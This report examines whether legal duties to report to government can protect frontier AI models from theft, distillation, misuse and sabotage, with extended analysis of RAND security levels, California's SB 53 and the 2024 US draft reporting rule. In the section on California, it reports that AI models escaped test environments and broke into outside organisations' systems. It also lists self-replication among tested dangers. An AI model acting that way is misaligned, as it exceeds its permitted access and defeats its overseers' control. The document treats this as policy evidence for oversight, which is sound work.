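# Can mandatory reporting to government keep advanced AI secure against foreign adversaries and non-state actors?

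## What is mandatory reporting, and what is it meant to protect?

In AI policy, mandatory reporting is a legal duty on developers of the most capable AI models to give a public authority specified information about their work. The information can concern a planned training run, the defences around a finished model, the results of tests for dangerous abilities, or a break-in. Security is one of several reasons governments want this information, since hostile states, criminals and terrorists would like to use these models. The argument is that a government can make theft and misuse harder if it knows what developers have built and how well they guard it.

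Such rules target frontier models. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) uses the term for models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones at the time of their development. A frontier model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called model weights. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers until the model answers well, and the finished weights hold most of what the developer paid for. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By December 2026, ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) put the investment behind the most powerful models in the billions.

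Someone who copies the file skips all of that. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND priced in 2024 at under half a cent for about 750 words, and the model's architecture, the fixed structure that the weights fit into. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model, because every request passes through servers it runs or rents. It can do none of this to a stolen copy on someone else's machines. The thief can remove the safeguards and, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, redistribute the modified model at scale, after which there is no single copy to seize. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares a stolen model to an open-weight one, whose weights anyone may download, except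 that the new holder has none of the legal, commercial or reputational reasons for care that restrain a legitimate developer.

### Four threats, and who is behind them

Most people who talk about AI security have theft of model weights in mind. RAND listed 38 ways to steal them, from exploiting unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-in. States are the most capable thieves, but criminal groups have the skills to use many of the same methods, and an employee may not need to break in at all. RAND's interviewees disagreed on many points but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

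Research secrets can also be stolen, and they are harder to guard than model weights. Weights run to terabytes and can be kept on a few monitored servers, whereas a new training method may take only a short conversation to explain. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked 20 experts about the problem, and the experts gave top priority to human sources: bribed staff, former employees and careless talk at conferences. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a stolen method improves every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. The eventual users are therefore likely to be states and large rival companies, even if a less well-equipped thief steals the secret and sells it to them.

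In distillation, an attacker asks a model a large number of questions and trains a second model on the answers, which gives it much of the first one's ability without a break-in. RAND counted this among its 38 routes. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a committee of the US Congress that the safeguards do not carry over with the ability, and he named foreign rivals as the main worry. Meserole has a stake in the issue because he heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the developers whose models the rivals copy. He also said that criminals benefit too once someone releases the copy openly, which is true regardless of his stake.

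Another threat is misuse, in which an attacker opens an account and asks the model for help with something harmful. Meserole reported that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents at every stage of a cyberattack, from scouting a target to carrying off its data, and that criminals with little skill were developing and selling AI-generated ransomware. Non-state actors matter most for this threat because misuse requires so little of them. Better security for the model's weights doesn't prevent it, so the developer has to rely on the model's refusals and on spotting bad customers.

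Sabotage is the least familiar of the four. The attacker tries to damage the model or its training data, perhaps so subtly that the developer notices only a disappointing result. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, argued that this danger would grow even if China caught up with American developers and had less to gain from stealing. She reasoned that once AI systems do much of AI research, progress may compound so fast that a competitor who loses a few weeks never recovers, giving each side a strong motive to delay the other. Her argument is based on incentives rather than known cases, and it depends heavily on how fast progress compounds. If she is right, the attacker is almost certainly a state, possibly working through an insider.

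Developers and researchers define "security" differently, which causes some confusion. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, puts theft, sabotage and manipulation under security, and dangerous use under safeguards. RAND's 2024 study covered only the theft, copying or mimicry of model weights. It excluded sabotage and the misuse of legitimate access, so a good mark on RAND's scale does not assure protection against either.

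### How strong are the defences?

That scale runs from Security Level 1 (SL1) to Security Level 5 (SL5), and RAND defined each level by the strongest attack its defences should stop. The staff and budgets in the table, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint from the 2024 study, are the attacker's, not the developer's.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough size of that attack |
|---|---|---|
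| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with good access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
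| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support |

Attackers at the two ends of the scale differ widely in ability. For example, when RAND (2024) announced the study, it said an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most sophisticated state might have more than an 80 percent chance. By RAND's definitions, a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacks in question, whereas one at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. The experts behind the scale disagreed widely about its upper end. Some thought the measures listed for SL3 would stop any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

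Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. At SL3, a developer reduces the number of people with access to the weights, requires them to use software that makes the weights hard to copy, and runs a programme to counter insider threats. At SL4, the developer stops relying on software alone at critical points and uses hardware to limit the flow of data. At SL5, it stores the weights on an isolated network, except where the model is in use.

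In 2024 RAND considered SL5, the top security level, impossible to achieve at the time, but that has changed at least in part. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 facilities that builders could construct today with proven technology. These facilities could only run finished models, and their connections would be so limited and their software so fixed that RAND recommends them mainly for national security and emergency work. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have also begun to set out what SL5 requires of AI data centres in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. SL3 is much easier to achieve. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks it into 262 controls and estimates that a developer could put them in place within six to 12 months.

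Leading developers have not quite reached that level. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported security assessments that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' practices, as saying on the record that neither is fully at SL3. The article also reports that Anthropic, in its August 2026 risk report, conceded that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and maintained that no leading developer had reached the level required. The essay *Closing the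 AI Security Gap* gives a slightly higher estimate, placing frontier companies broadly at SL3 and crediting Anthropic with some SL4 measures.

There has been some progress. In September 2024, Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company met SL3, and in May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. These are different people's judgments, not repeated measurements, so the trend is rough. The level itself matters more than the trend, because a developer at SL3 should usually defeat a criminal gang but has no good reason to expect to defeat a foreign intelligence service. Raising the level also takes time and staff. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, Anthropic said that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work. The same article notes that the *Financial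 Times* reported no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

### What a reporting duty consists of

Much of this latest information became public because two people spoke anonymously to a newspaper. A reporting duty would routinely put such information before an authority. How useful the information is depends on when legislators require the report, what they require it to contain, who receives it, and whether anyone publishes it.

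Periodic reports are due on fixed dates. Anthropic (2026), in a policy proposal, suggested that developers publish a risk report at least every six months. Incident reports are due within a set time after a developer discovers a specified event, such as the theft of weights. Periodic reports can reveal weak defences before anyone exploits them, but they quickly become outdated. Incident reports provide recent information, but only if the developer detects the event.

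Either way, the law needs a reporting trigger, a definition of the activity or event that creates the duty to report. For the development of new models, legislators have favoured a compute threshold, which applies the rule to training runs that use more than a set amount of computation. In 2024, Belfield described 10<sup>26</sup> operations as the emerging standard. A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can estimate the computation before training, but often learns what a model can do only afterwards, when the weights already exist and someone could steal them.

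As for content, Belfield sorted the requirements then emerging into four groups:

- notice of a frontier training run before it starts;
- a description of physical and cyber defences;
- notice of large data centres and of large computing jobs for foreign customers;
- the results of safety tests.

The description of defences is relevant to theft and sabotage, and the test results are relevant to misuse. Nothing in the list obviously covers the fourth threat, distillation.

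The choice of who receives a report is often tied to whether it is published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two arrangements for the same kind of document, a company's written policy on catastrophic risk. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice give the policy to the EU's AI Office. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs, so the state sees the same version of this document as the public. A company can describe its defences in a confidential report in more detail than it could sensibly publish, but a public report lets outside researchers check the company's account.

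None of these choices obliges a developer to improve its security. A company whose defences reach only SL2 would comply with a reporting duty by truthfully telling the authority so. A security standard set at SL3 would require the company to do better. An audit would have someone else check whether it actually meets SL2. If the company needed a licence, it could not train or release the model until the authority approved. RAND's security levels do not oblige developers to improve either, since RAND offered them as guidelines and said expressly that they were not a compliance regime.

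In practice the instruments overlap. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They class reporting and audits together as ways to verify that a firm meets requirements set elsewhere in the regime, and they treat penalties as a separate element. On that view, a reporting duty without such requirements leaves nothing to verify. Belfield sketches how reporting could also grow into a stronger duty, from giving notice of a training run to submitting a risk assessment and eventually to requesting permission, much as with rocket launches.

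The quality of what a company reports also matters. Stelling and colleagues scored the policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. The scores measure the companies' written policies, not their practices. But many of the policies rely on phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard for an official to tell whether a company has kept its promises.

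The US government nonetheless claimed that reporting was important to AI security. On September 9, 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would have made developers report on their activities, cyber defences and test results. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) said the information would be "vital" for ensuring that the technology could withstand cyberattacks and had "limited risk of misuse by foreign adversaries or non-state actors". The officials quoted in the announcement spoke of keeping pace with AI and understanding what the models could do, but none of them explained how filing a report would make a model harder to steal or misuse.

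## How can a report to government make an AI system more secure?

Researchers had tried to supply that explanation before BIS proposed its rule. Earlier in 2024, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, had given three purposes for reporting: to make governments and developers aware of new risks, to push developers towards safer practice, and to let policymakers see enough to regulate well. O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, had listed what officials could do with a report once they had it. A year later Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, made the case for disclosure to the state where many of the leading developers are based. Between them, these works describe four ways a report could improve security:

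- the government warns other developers about an attack that one of them has seen;
- the government and others prepare defences against a dangerous ability that a developer has found in its model;
- developers improve their security because they must describe it;
- lawmakers learn what rules they need.

### Warning other developers

Suppose a foreign intelligence service breaks into one developer's network through a flaw in software that all the leading developers use. If the victim reports how the break-in worked, officials can tell the other developers, who can then fix the flaw before the same group attacks them.

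Kolt and colleagues want developers to share complete reports of such breaches, including leaks of model weights by insiders, with both the government and one another. Commercially sensitive details, such as how a company trains its models, would go only to the government. Bommasani and colleagues add that different companies' models often share weaknesses. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards) may work on several companies' models, so a warning can help protect against misuse as well as theft.

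O'Brien and colleagues found that companies shared little about their test results with each other, partly because they feared leaking trade secrets and partly because they were unsure whether antitrust law allowed it. A public office could pass warnings between them. The California Report suggests that agencies remove the reporting company's name and pass on the findings that other developers could use.

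*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes the most forceful version of this idea. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't threaten national security, with evidence for each claim. Anything that weakened a claim would count as an incident. For example, if the developer had claimed that the model couldn't help a non-specialist find and exploit software flaws, and a non-specialist then used it to do so, the developer would have to report this within 24 hours, even if nobody had been harmed. The government would help contain the damage and investigate the cause. It could then order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness.

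That last power matters because the recipient of a mere warning can ignore it. But Ortega's proposal covers only models already available to the public, so it addresses misuse much better than the theft of an unreleased model.

### The warning is a chain

A report can protect a second developer only if six things happen. The first victim must detect the attack, the attack must meet the reporting trigger, and the victim must report it in time. Then someone competent must read the report, the report must lead to action, and the action must work.

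The chances therefore multiply. The table uses invented figures, chosen only to show the arithmetic.

| Link | Invented chance that it holds | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The developer detects the attack | 0.5 | 50% |
| The attack meets the trigger | 0.6 | 30% |
| The developer reports it in time | 0.8 | 24% |
| Someone competent reads the report | 0.7 | 17% |
| The report leads to action | 0.5 | 8% |
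| The action works | 0.5 | 4% |

Only about 4 percent of attacks would lead to a warning that protected anyone, even though each link in the chain would hold at least half the time. Legislators have the most direct control over the reporting trigger, because they write it. But a trigger that covered every attack a developer detected would raise the total only to 7 percent. For half of attacks to lead to a protective warning, each link would have to hold about 89 percent of the time.

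Multiplying the average detection rate by the average reporting rate can understate the share of attacks that get reported, because a developer that is good at detecting attacks is probably also good at reporting them. Suppose (again with invented figures) that half of developers detect 90 percent of attacks and report 90 percent of those, while the other half detect 10 percent and report 10 percent of those. Both averages are 50 percent, and multiplying them gives 25 percent, but the true share is 41 percent.

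Repeated attacks also make a successful warning more likely. If the same group uses the same method on five developers, only one of them has to notice and report it in time, and on the table's figures the chance of that rises from 40 percent to 92 percent. But all five depend on the same legal trigger and the same government office, so the chance of a successful warning rises only to about 10 percent. A perfect trigger would bring it only to 16 percent, because the office would still often fail to act.

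There is some evidence about the real links, but not enough to replace the invented numbers. On detection, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. The study counted only incidents that somebody noticed in live services, so it doesn't provide a detection rate for break-ins. It does suggest that automated monitoring misses many incidents, and break-ins may be harder to detect than software faults because spies try to hide.

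The reporting trigger can miss the kind of attack that worries governments most. Sidhu and colleagues quote California's SB 53, which counts unauthorised access to model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A spy who copies the weights injures nobody at the time, so that clause wouldn't require the developer to report the theft. The law also generally allows 15 days for a report, which is too long if the attacker attacks another developer within a week.

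Kolt and colleagues say that a government body needs four things to be a suitable recipient of reports: the ability to keep the information secret, the technical skill to understand it, the authority and resources to respond, and independence. They say governments still have to build this combination. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that a related office, which would receive reports of dangerous abilities and pass them on, would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. This is a rough figure, adapted from the budget of an existing cybersecurity programme, but it suggests that a government could afford a competent recipient.

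Existing laws do little to ensure that reports lead to warnings. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that none of the reporting duties in the laws and policies it examined required anyone to combine reports from different companies or compare them across models. In California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but that list doesn't include other developers, who would need the warning.

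A government could test the chain by staging a harmless break-in at one developer, with the agreement of a few senior people there, and timing how long a useful warning took to reach the other developers. Real cases would provide stronger evidence if a developer found or blocked an intruder because of a warning that began with another company's report. If warnings usually arrived after the attacker had already reached the other developers, or told them to install patches they already knew about, that would count heavily against this use of reporting.

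### Preparing for a dangerous ability

O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts and designed a system for handling "dual-use capabilities", which they define as abilities that pose a serious risk to security or public safety and may also be useful for defence. Whoever finds such an ability, usually the developer in its own tests, reports it to a coordinating office. The office checks the report and sends it to defenders, meaning the agencies and companies that can reduce the damage.

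In a worked example, a developer discovers partway through training that its model has become much better at breaking into the computers that run critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts the US cybersecurity agency CISA. CISA confirms the result, and the developer tightens security around the model. Government agencies then use the same model to find weaknesses in infrastructure so that operators can patch them. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little.

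For biology, the government could ask companies that make DNA to order to screen customers' requests better. Much screening looks for sequences that resemble known pathogens. A new pathogen might not resemble a known one, so O'Brien and colleagues propose methods that don't rely on resemblance alone. Officials could also order tests of other models of similar size to see whether they have the ability too, or require the developer to protect the weights better.

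Most of this does not depend on catching an intruder, so the arithmetic of the warning chain does not apply. The developer can run its tests on a schedule, and a single report can lead to defences against everyone who later obtains the ability, whether they stole the model, copied it or built their own. The process can still fail if the tests do not reveal the ability, the developer does not report it, or the defenders do not finish their work before an adversary can use it.

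Time is the main difficulty. O'Brien and colleagues say their approach can succeed only if adversaries don't yet know that the ability exists or can't get a model that has it. In their example, defenders have a year, but more recent evidence suggests they may get less. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The closed models were still clearly ahead, but defenders can no longer prepare in private for an ability that anyone can download. Woodward and Rogoyski also warn that AI may be finding software flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If so, an early report would help only organisations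 with the staff to install the patches.

DNA screening may be a better case, because someone who designs a pathogen and needs to order the DNA has to get past the companies that make it. Computer networks, by contrast, have many owners, and each has to install the patch.

A report to government can improve security by leading to a patch or screening rule that is in place before adversaries gain the ability it guards against. The report adds less if defenders could have learned the same thing from the news. Anthropic, for example, publicly announced that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. A reporting duty helps when it gets such news to defenders earlier, or from a company that would otherwise have kept quiet.

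### Having to describe one's own security

Kolt and colleagues argue, as does the California Report, that if companies have to disclose how they manage risk, careless developers will invest more in safety to avoid looking bad beside careful ones and attracting extra scrutiny. The California Report calls this a "race to the top". It applies the argument to the protection of model weights in particular, because outsiders often couldn't tell whether leading developers used basic measures such as limits on access and programmes to detect disloyal staff.

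Writing the report might improve security even before anyone reads it. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers list the known flaws in the software and hardware they use and explain why they still use those products. Someone at the company then has to find the flaws and take responsibility for leaving them unfixed. That person might well decide to fix a few instead, although Kolt and colleagues offer no measurements of this effect.

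Of the four, this is the most direct defence against theft. It can strengthen a developer's security before anyone attacks. It doesn't depend on detecting the attacker or on a quick government response, so the chain's arithmetic hardly applies to it.

But the company can also improve the description without improving its defences. The vague policies that Stelling and colleagues scored show how easily a company can write about security without committing itself to much. The California Report describes how tobacco companies distorted public understanding of the harm from smoking despite strong evidence, and concludes that transparency needs independent checks. Its race to the top depends on companies publicly disclosing their measures and someone else verifying them. A confidential report to an agency would create no public pressure, though an official might still ask difficult questions.

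People who favour disclosure disagree about how much SB 53 achieves without such checks. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can, and that transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to find out whether developers keep those commitments. Enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Security against the theft of model weights is hard to enforce this way, because a weak internal network looks the same from outside as a strong one.

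Testing whether disclosure works would require measuring the defences themselves. Hired attackers could try to reach the weights before a reporting duty took effect and again a year or two later. SB 53 also allows a rough comparison between companies, because only frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a full account of how they manage catastrophic risks, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). If their defences improved faster than those of smaller frontier developers, that would weakly support the argument for disclosure, since there are few such companies and the large ones have more money to spend on security. If the published documents grew longer while the hired attackers did just as well as before, that would count against the argument.

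### Showing lawmakers what rules they need

The California Report points out that a government needs to know what developers do before it can write sensible rules and decide where to enforce them. As an example of what happens without that knowledge, Kolt and colleagues cite early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which didn't address foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

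*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but waiting may expose society to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for later laws. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* similarly describes disclosure as the "information infrastructure" for future policy.

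Events in California in 2026 suggest how reporting could make AI systems more secure. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations. OpenAI then asked the state to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for such conduct during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the state's recommendations followed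 in November and included mandatory standards, independent testing and wider incident reporting.

Lawmakers can clearly learn from incidents quickly. It is less clear from this case whether they need a reporting duty to do so, because the companies had announced the incidents publicly. These incidents also did not involve a foreign adversary. A company has much less reason to announce that a foreign intelligence service has stolen its weights, so a legal duty to report could add the most in such cases.

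This kind of learning can work even when many reports are missing. On the invented figures in the table, developers would report 24 of every 100 attacks in time. Failing to report the other 76 in time would be a serious problem for the developers attacked, but 24 cases might be enough to show that attackers kept getting in with stolen passwords. A rule against weak passwords would then protect every developer. However, a new rule can take a year or more to arrive, so it wouldn't help a company that is already under attack.

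The 24 cases also have to resemble the other 76. If developers mostly detect clumsy criminals, lawmakers will write rules to stop them and conclude that foreign intelligence services are a minor problem. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found a similar distortion in public databases of AI incidents, which draw on news stories and overrepresent sudden, dramatic events. They also warn against reading much into the number of reports, which can rise because AI causes harm more often, because more people use it, or because people are more willing to report.

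Better evidence may arrive soon. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* notes that from 2027 the state will publish anonymised summaries of incident reports. Lawmakers will have learned something from mandatory reporting if later rules address weaknesses that appeared in those reports and hadn't already appeared in the press, but little if they still respond mainly to company announcements.

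## How would the US reporting rule of 2024 have worked?

BIS's press release did not explain how a report would make a model harder to steal. The draft rule goes somewhat further. The Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, published it on September 11, 2024. The rule remains the most detailed reporting scheme the federal government has written for frontier AI. It never took effect, but BIS ran a compulsory survey on the same subjects earlier that year.

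### From executive order to draft rule

The rule began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require companies to report on "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), trained on broad data, useful in many contexts, and good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its examples of such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses, since a thief could remove the safeguards.

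On the day Biden signed the order, the Department of Commerce announced that BIS would require developers to report how they tested their models and protected them from theft.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which helps the government ensure that American industry can supply the country's defence, to compel answers from private companies. The Act lets the President require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, including for studies of what industry can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already used it for compulsory surveys of other industries, according to the bureau's page for one of them. Some Republicans in Congress objected to extending the Act to AI models. Because the rule relied on this Act, BIS had to justify each question by what the defence industry needed.

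### Who would have had to report

The draft had two reporting triggers. One was a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The other was a computing cluster that could in theory perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for AI training, with its machines linked at more than 300 gigabits per second. A company would have had to notify BIS if it met either trigger or planned to within six months.

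The two thresholds fit together. A cluster exactly at the speed threshold, working at full speed, would reach the training threshold in

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 10<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum speed, partly because chips wait for data from other chips. At 40 percent of that maximum, the same run would take 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. So the cluster trigger covered clusters that could train a reportable model in about a month. The owner of a cluster half as fast would not have had to report it, but a developer that used it for 58 days would have had to report the training run.

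Most of the computation in training consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. The draft required companies to count this as two operations, so that they could not halve their totals by counting it as one.

BIS was less careful about what counts as a single run. The order's interim threshold covered any *model* trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, whereas the draft covered any *training run* above that figure. The draft defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, including later fine-tuning, but did not say whether to add the stages together. If a developer had used 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model's initial training and another 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> to improve it by rewarding good answers, the total of 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> would have exceeded the order's threshold. Under the draft, the developer could have argued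 that these were two runs, both too small to report.

BIS changed the order's definition of a cluster in two ways. The order had covered only machines in a single data centre, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second. BIS dropped the single-data-centre condition, so a company could not have avoided the rule just by splitting its machines between two sites joined by a fast enough link. It also raised the networking speed to 300 gigabits per second, which would have exempted some clusters that the order covered. BIS invited comments on both the training and the cluster thresholds, so none of these figures was final.

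The order had also set a much lower threshold, 10<sup>23</sup> operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The cluster in the example could do that much computing in 42 minutes at 40 percent of full speed. BIS left these models to a separate survey. A specialised biology model might interest a terrorist more than a chatbot would, but the quarterly reports would not have covered it unless its developer used a thousand times the computing in the order's threshold.

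The duty would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. A foreign company training a model abroad would not have had to report to BIS. Officials would have learned what American developers had that could be stolen, but would have needed intelligence agencies to learn what an adversary had built or stolen.

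BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them rich technology firms, and that the total reporting burden would be 5,000 hours a year. It said the training threshold was higher than the computation used to train all or virtually all models then in use. The rule was meant mainly for the next generation of models.

### Notices, questions and answers

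Each quarter, a company with something to report would have emailed BIS a list of the training runs and clusters it planned for the next six months. The emails would have been due on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. If BIS found the answers incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to correct them, and it would have had seven days to answer any request for clarification. A company that had once given notice but had no further plans would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop reporting.

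The questions had to address four subjects:

- current and planned work on dual-use foundation models, including the physical and cyber defences that protect the training process from "sophisticated threats";
- who owns and who holds the model weights, and how the company protects them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm or reveal its flaws, and what the company did in response;
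- other information about the models' safety and reliability, or about risks to national security.

The first three subjects relate to sabotage, theft and misuse respectively, and distillation could have come up only under the fourth. BIS could also ask about other things, and it would have needed to, because none of the four subjects specifically covers clusters. The executive order required owners to report the location and computing power of their clusters, but the draft left BIS to ask for this in its follow-up.

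The timetable was adequate for a run planned well ahead. A developer that decided in March to start training on June 1 would have had to tell BIS by April 15. If BIS had sent its questions that day, the answers would have been due on May 15, about two weeks before training began. Officials who learned from the answers that the developer had weak defences would have had those two weeks to raise the matter, though the rule gave BIS no power to delay the run.

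A developer might not have had to report a run in advance if it planned the run at shorter notice. For example, it could have decided on April 20, five days after the quarterly deadline, to carry out a run in June on the cluster described earlier.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 15 | The developer sends its quarterly email, which does not mention the run |
| April 20 | The developer decides on the run |
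| June 1 | Training starts |
| About June 30 | Training ends, and the finished weights exist |
| July 15 | The developer first notifies BIS |
| August 14 | Answers are due, if BIS sent its questions on July 15 |

Someone could have been trying to steal the finished model for about six weeks before BIS learned how the developer guarded the weights. If BIS then found the answers incomplete and also needed a clarification, the process would have run into September.

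The rule might not have required even the July notice. BIS's introduction to the rule said that reports would cover activities in the past quarter as well as those planned for the next six months. But the legal text told companies to identify only activities "planned in the six months following notification". By July 15 the June run would already have started, so a developer with nothing else planned could have argued that it did not have to mention the run.

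This was probably a drafting error, and BIS could have corrected it in the final rule. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI regulation, asked BIS in a public comment to include earlier activities explicitly. The institute also wanted an up-to-date overview of security practices every quarter, and notice of unexpected model behaviour within a week of discovery. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, argued that BIS had not justified quarterly reports and should ask for them once a year. If annual reports had been due in April, BIS would first have learned of the June run more than nine months after it ended.

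In 2024, companies would probably rarely have decided on and finished such a large run within three months, because these runs are expensive and developers have to reserve the chips well in advance. But the three-month interval becomes less suitable as clusters grow. A cluster ten times faster than the threshold could finish the same run in about three days.

A more serious weakness of quarterly reporting was that, under the draft, the theft of a model's weights would not by itself have required the developer to tell BIS anything. BIS could have asked about thefts in its questions, but even then, if spies had copied the weights on April 16, the developer might not have had to say so until August 14, 120 days later. A warning that late would do little for other developers that the same group was attacking. The Future of Life Institute's one-week deadline would not necessarily have solved this,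 since it covered how models behave, not break-ins.

### How BIS justified the questions

Because of the Defense Production Act, BIS began its case for the rule with the needs of the armed forces. BIS wrote that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that more capable models would improve their products. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies could build such models, whether the models were reliable, and whether anyone could tamper with them.

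The government cannot depend on a model unless it knows the model can withstand cyberattacks by hostile actors, who might disable or manipulate it. BIS therefore wanted to know about developers' cyber defences, resources and practices, so that officials could decide which models were secure enough for products essential to national defence, and whether the government needed to act to make the industry's products more secure.

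This is how a customer reasons, and it could improve security in a way that the researchers discussed earlier did not emphasise. A developer that wants its model in military products has a commercial reason to defend it well if the government might reject a weak one. But the incentive depends on officials using companies' answers to decide which models to reject. On its page for another compulsory survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security says that a company's answers will not affect its eligibility for government funding. Such a promise encourages honest answers but removes some of the pressure to improve. The AI rule contained neither that promise nor a procedure for rejecting insecure models. A developer that earned most of its money from civilian customers could also have afforded to lose its military ones.

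BIS made a separate argument about foreign adversaries and non-state actors. They might use the models to develop weapons, so the defence industry had to prepare. The government therefore needed the results of red-team tests on four dangers:

- help with biological weapons for non-state actors;
- the discovery and exploitation of software flaws;
- the use of software to influence real or virtual events;
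- a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

According to the draft, these results would help the government decide whether to invest in countering dangerous abilities or in ensuring "adequate safeguards" against theft and misuse. Countering dangerous abilities is the preparation that O'Brien and colleagues had described. BIS's reasoning is plausible, though the rule did not say which agency would receive the results or what that agency would do with them.

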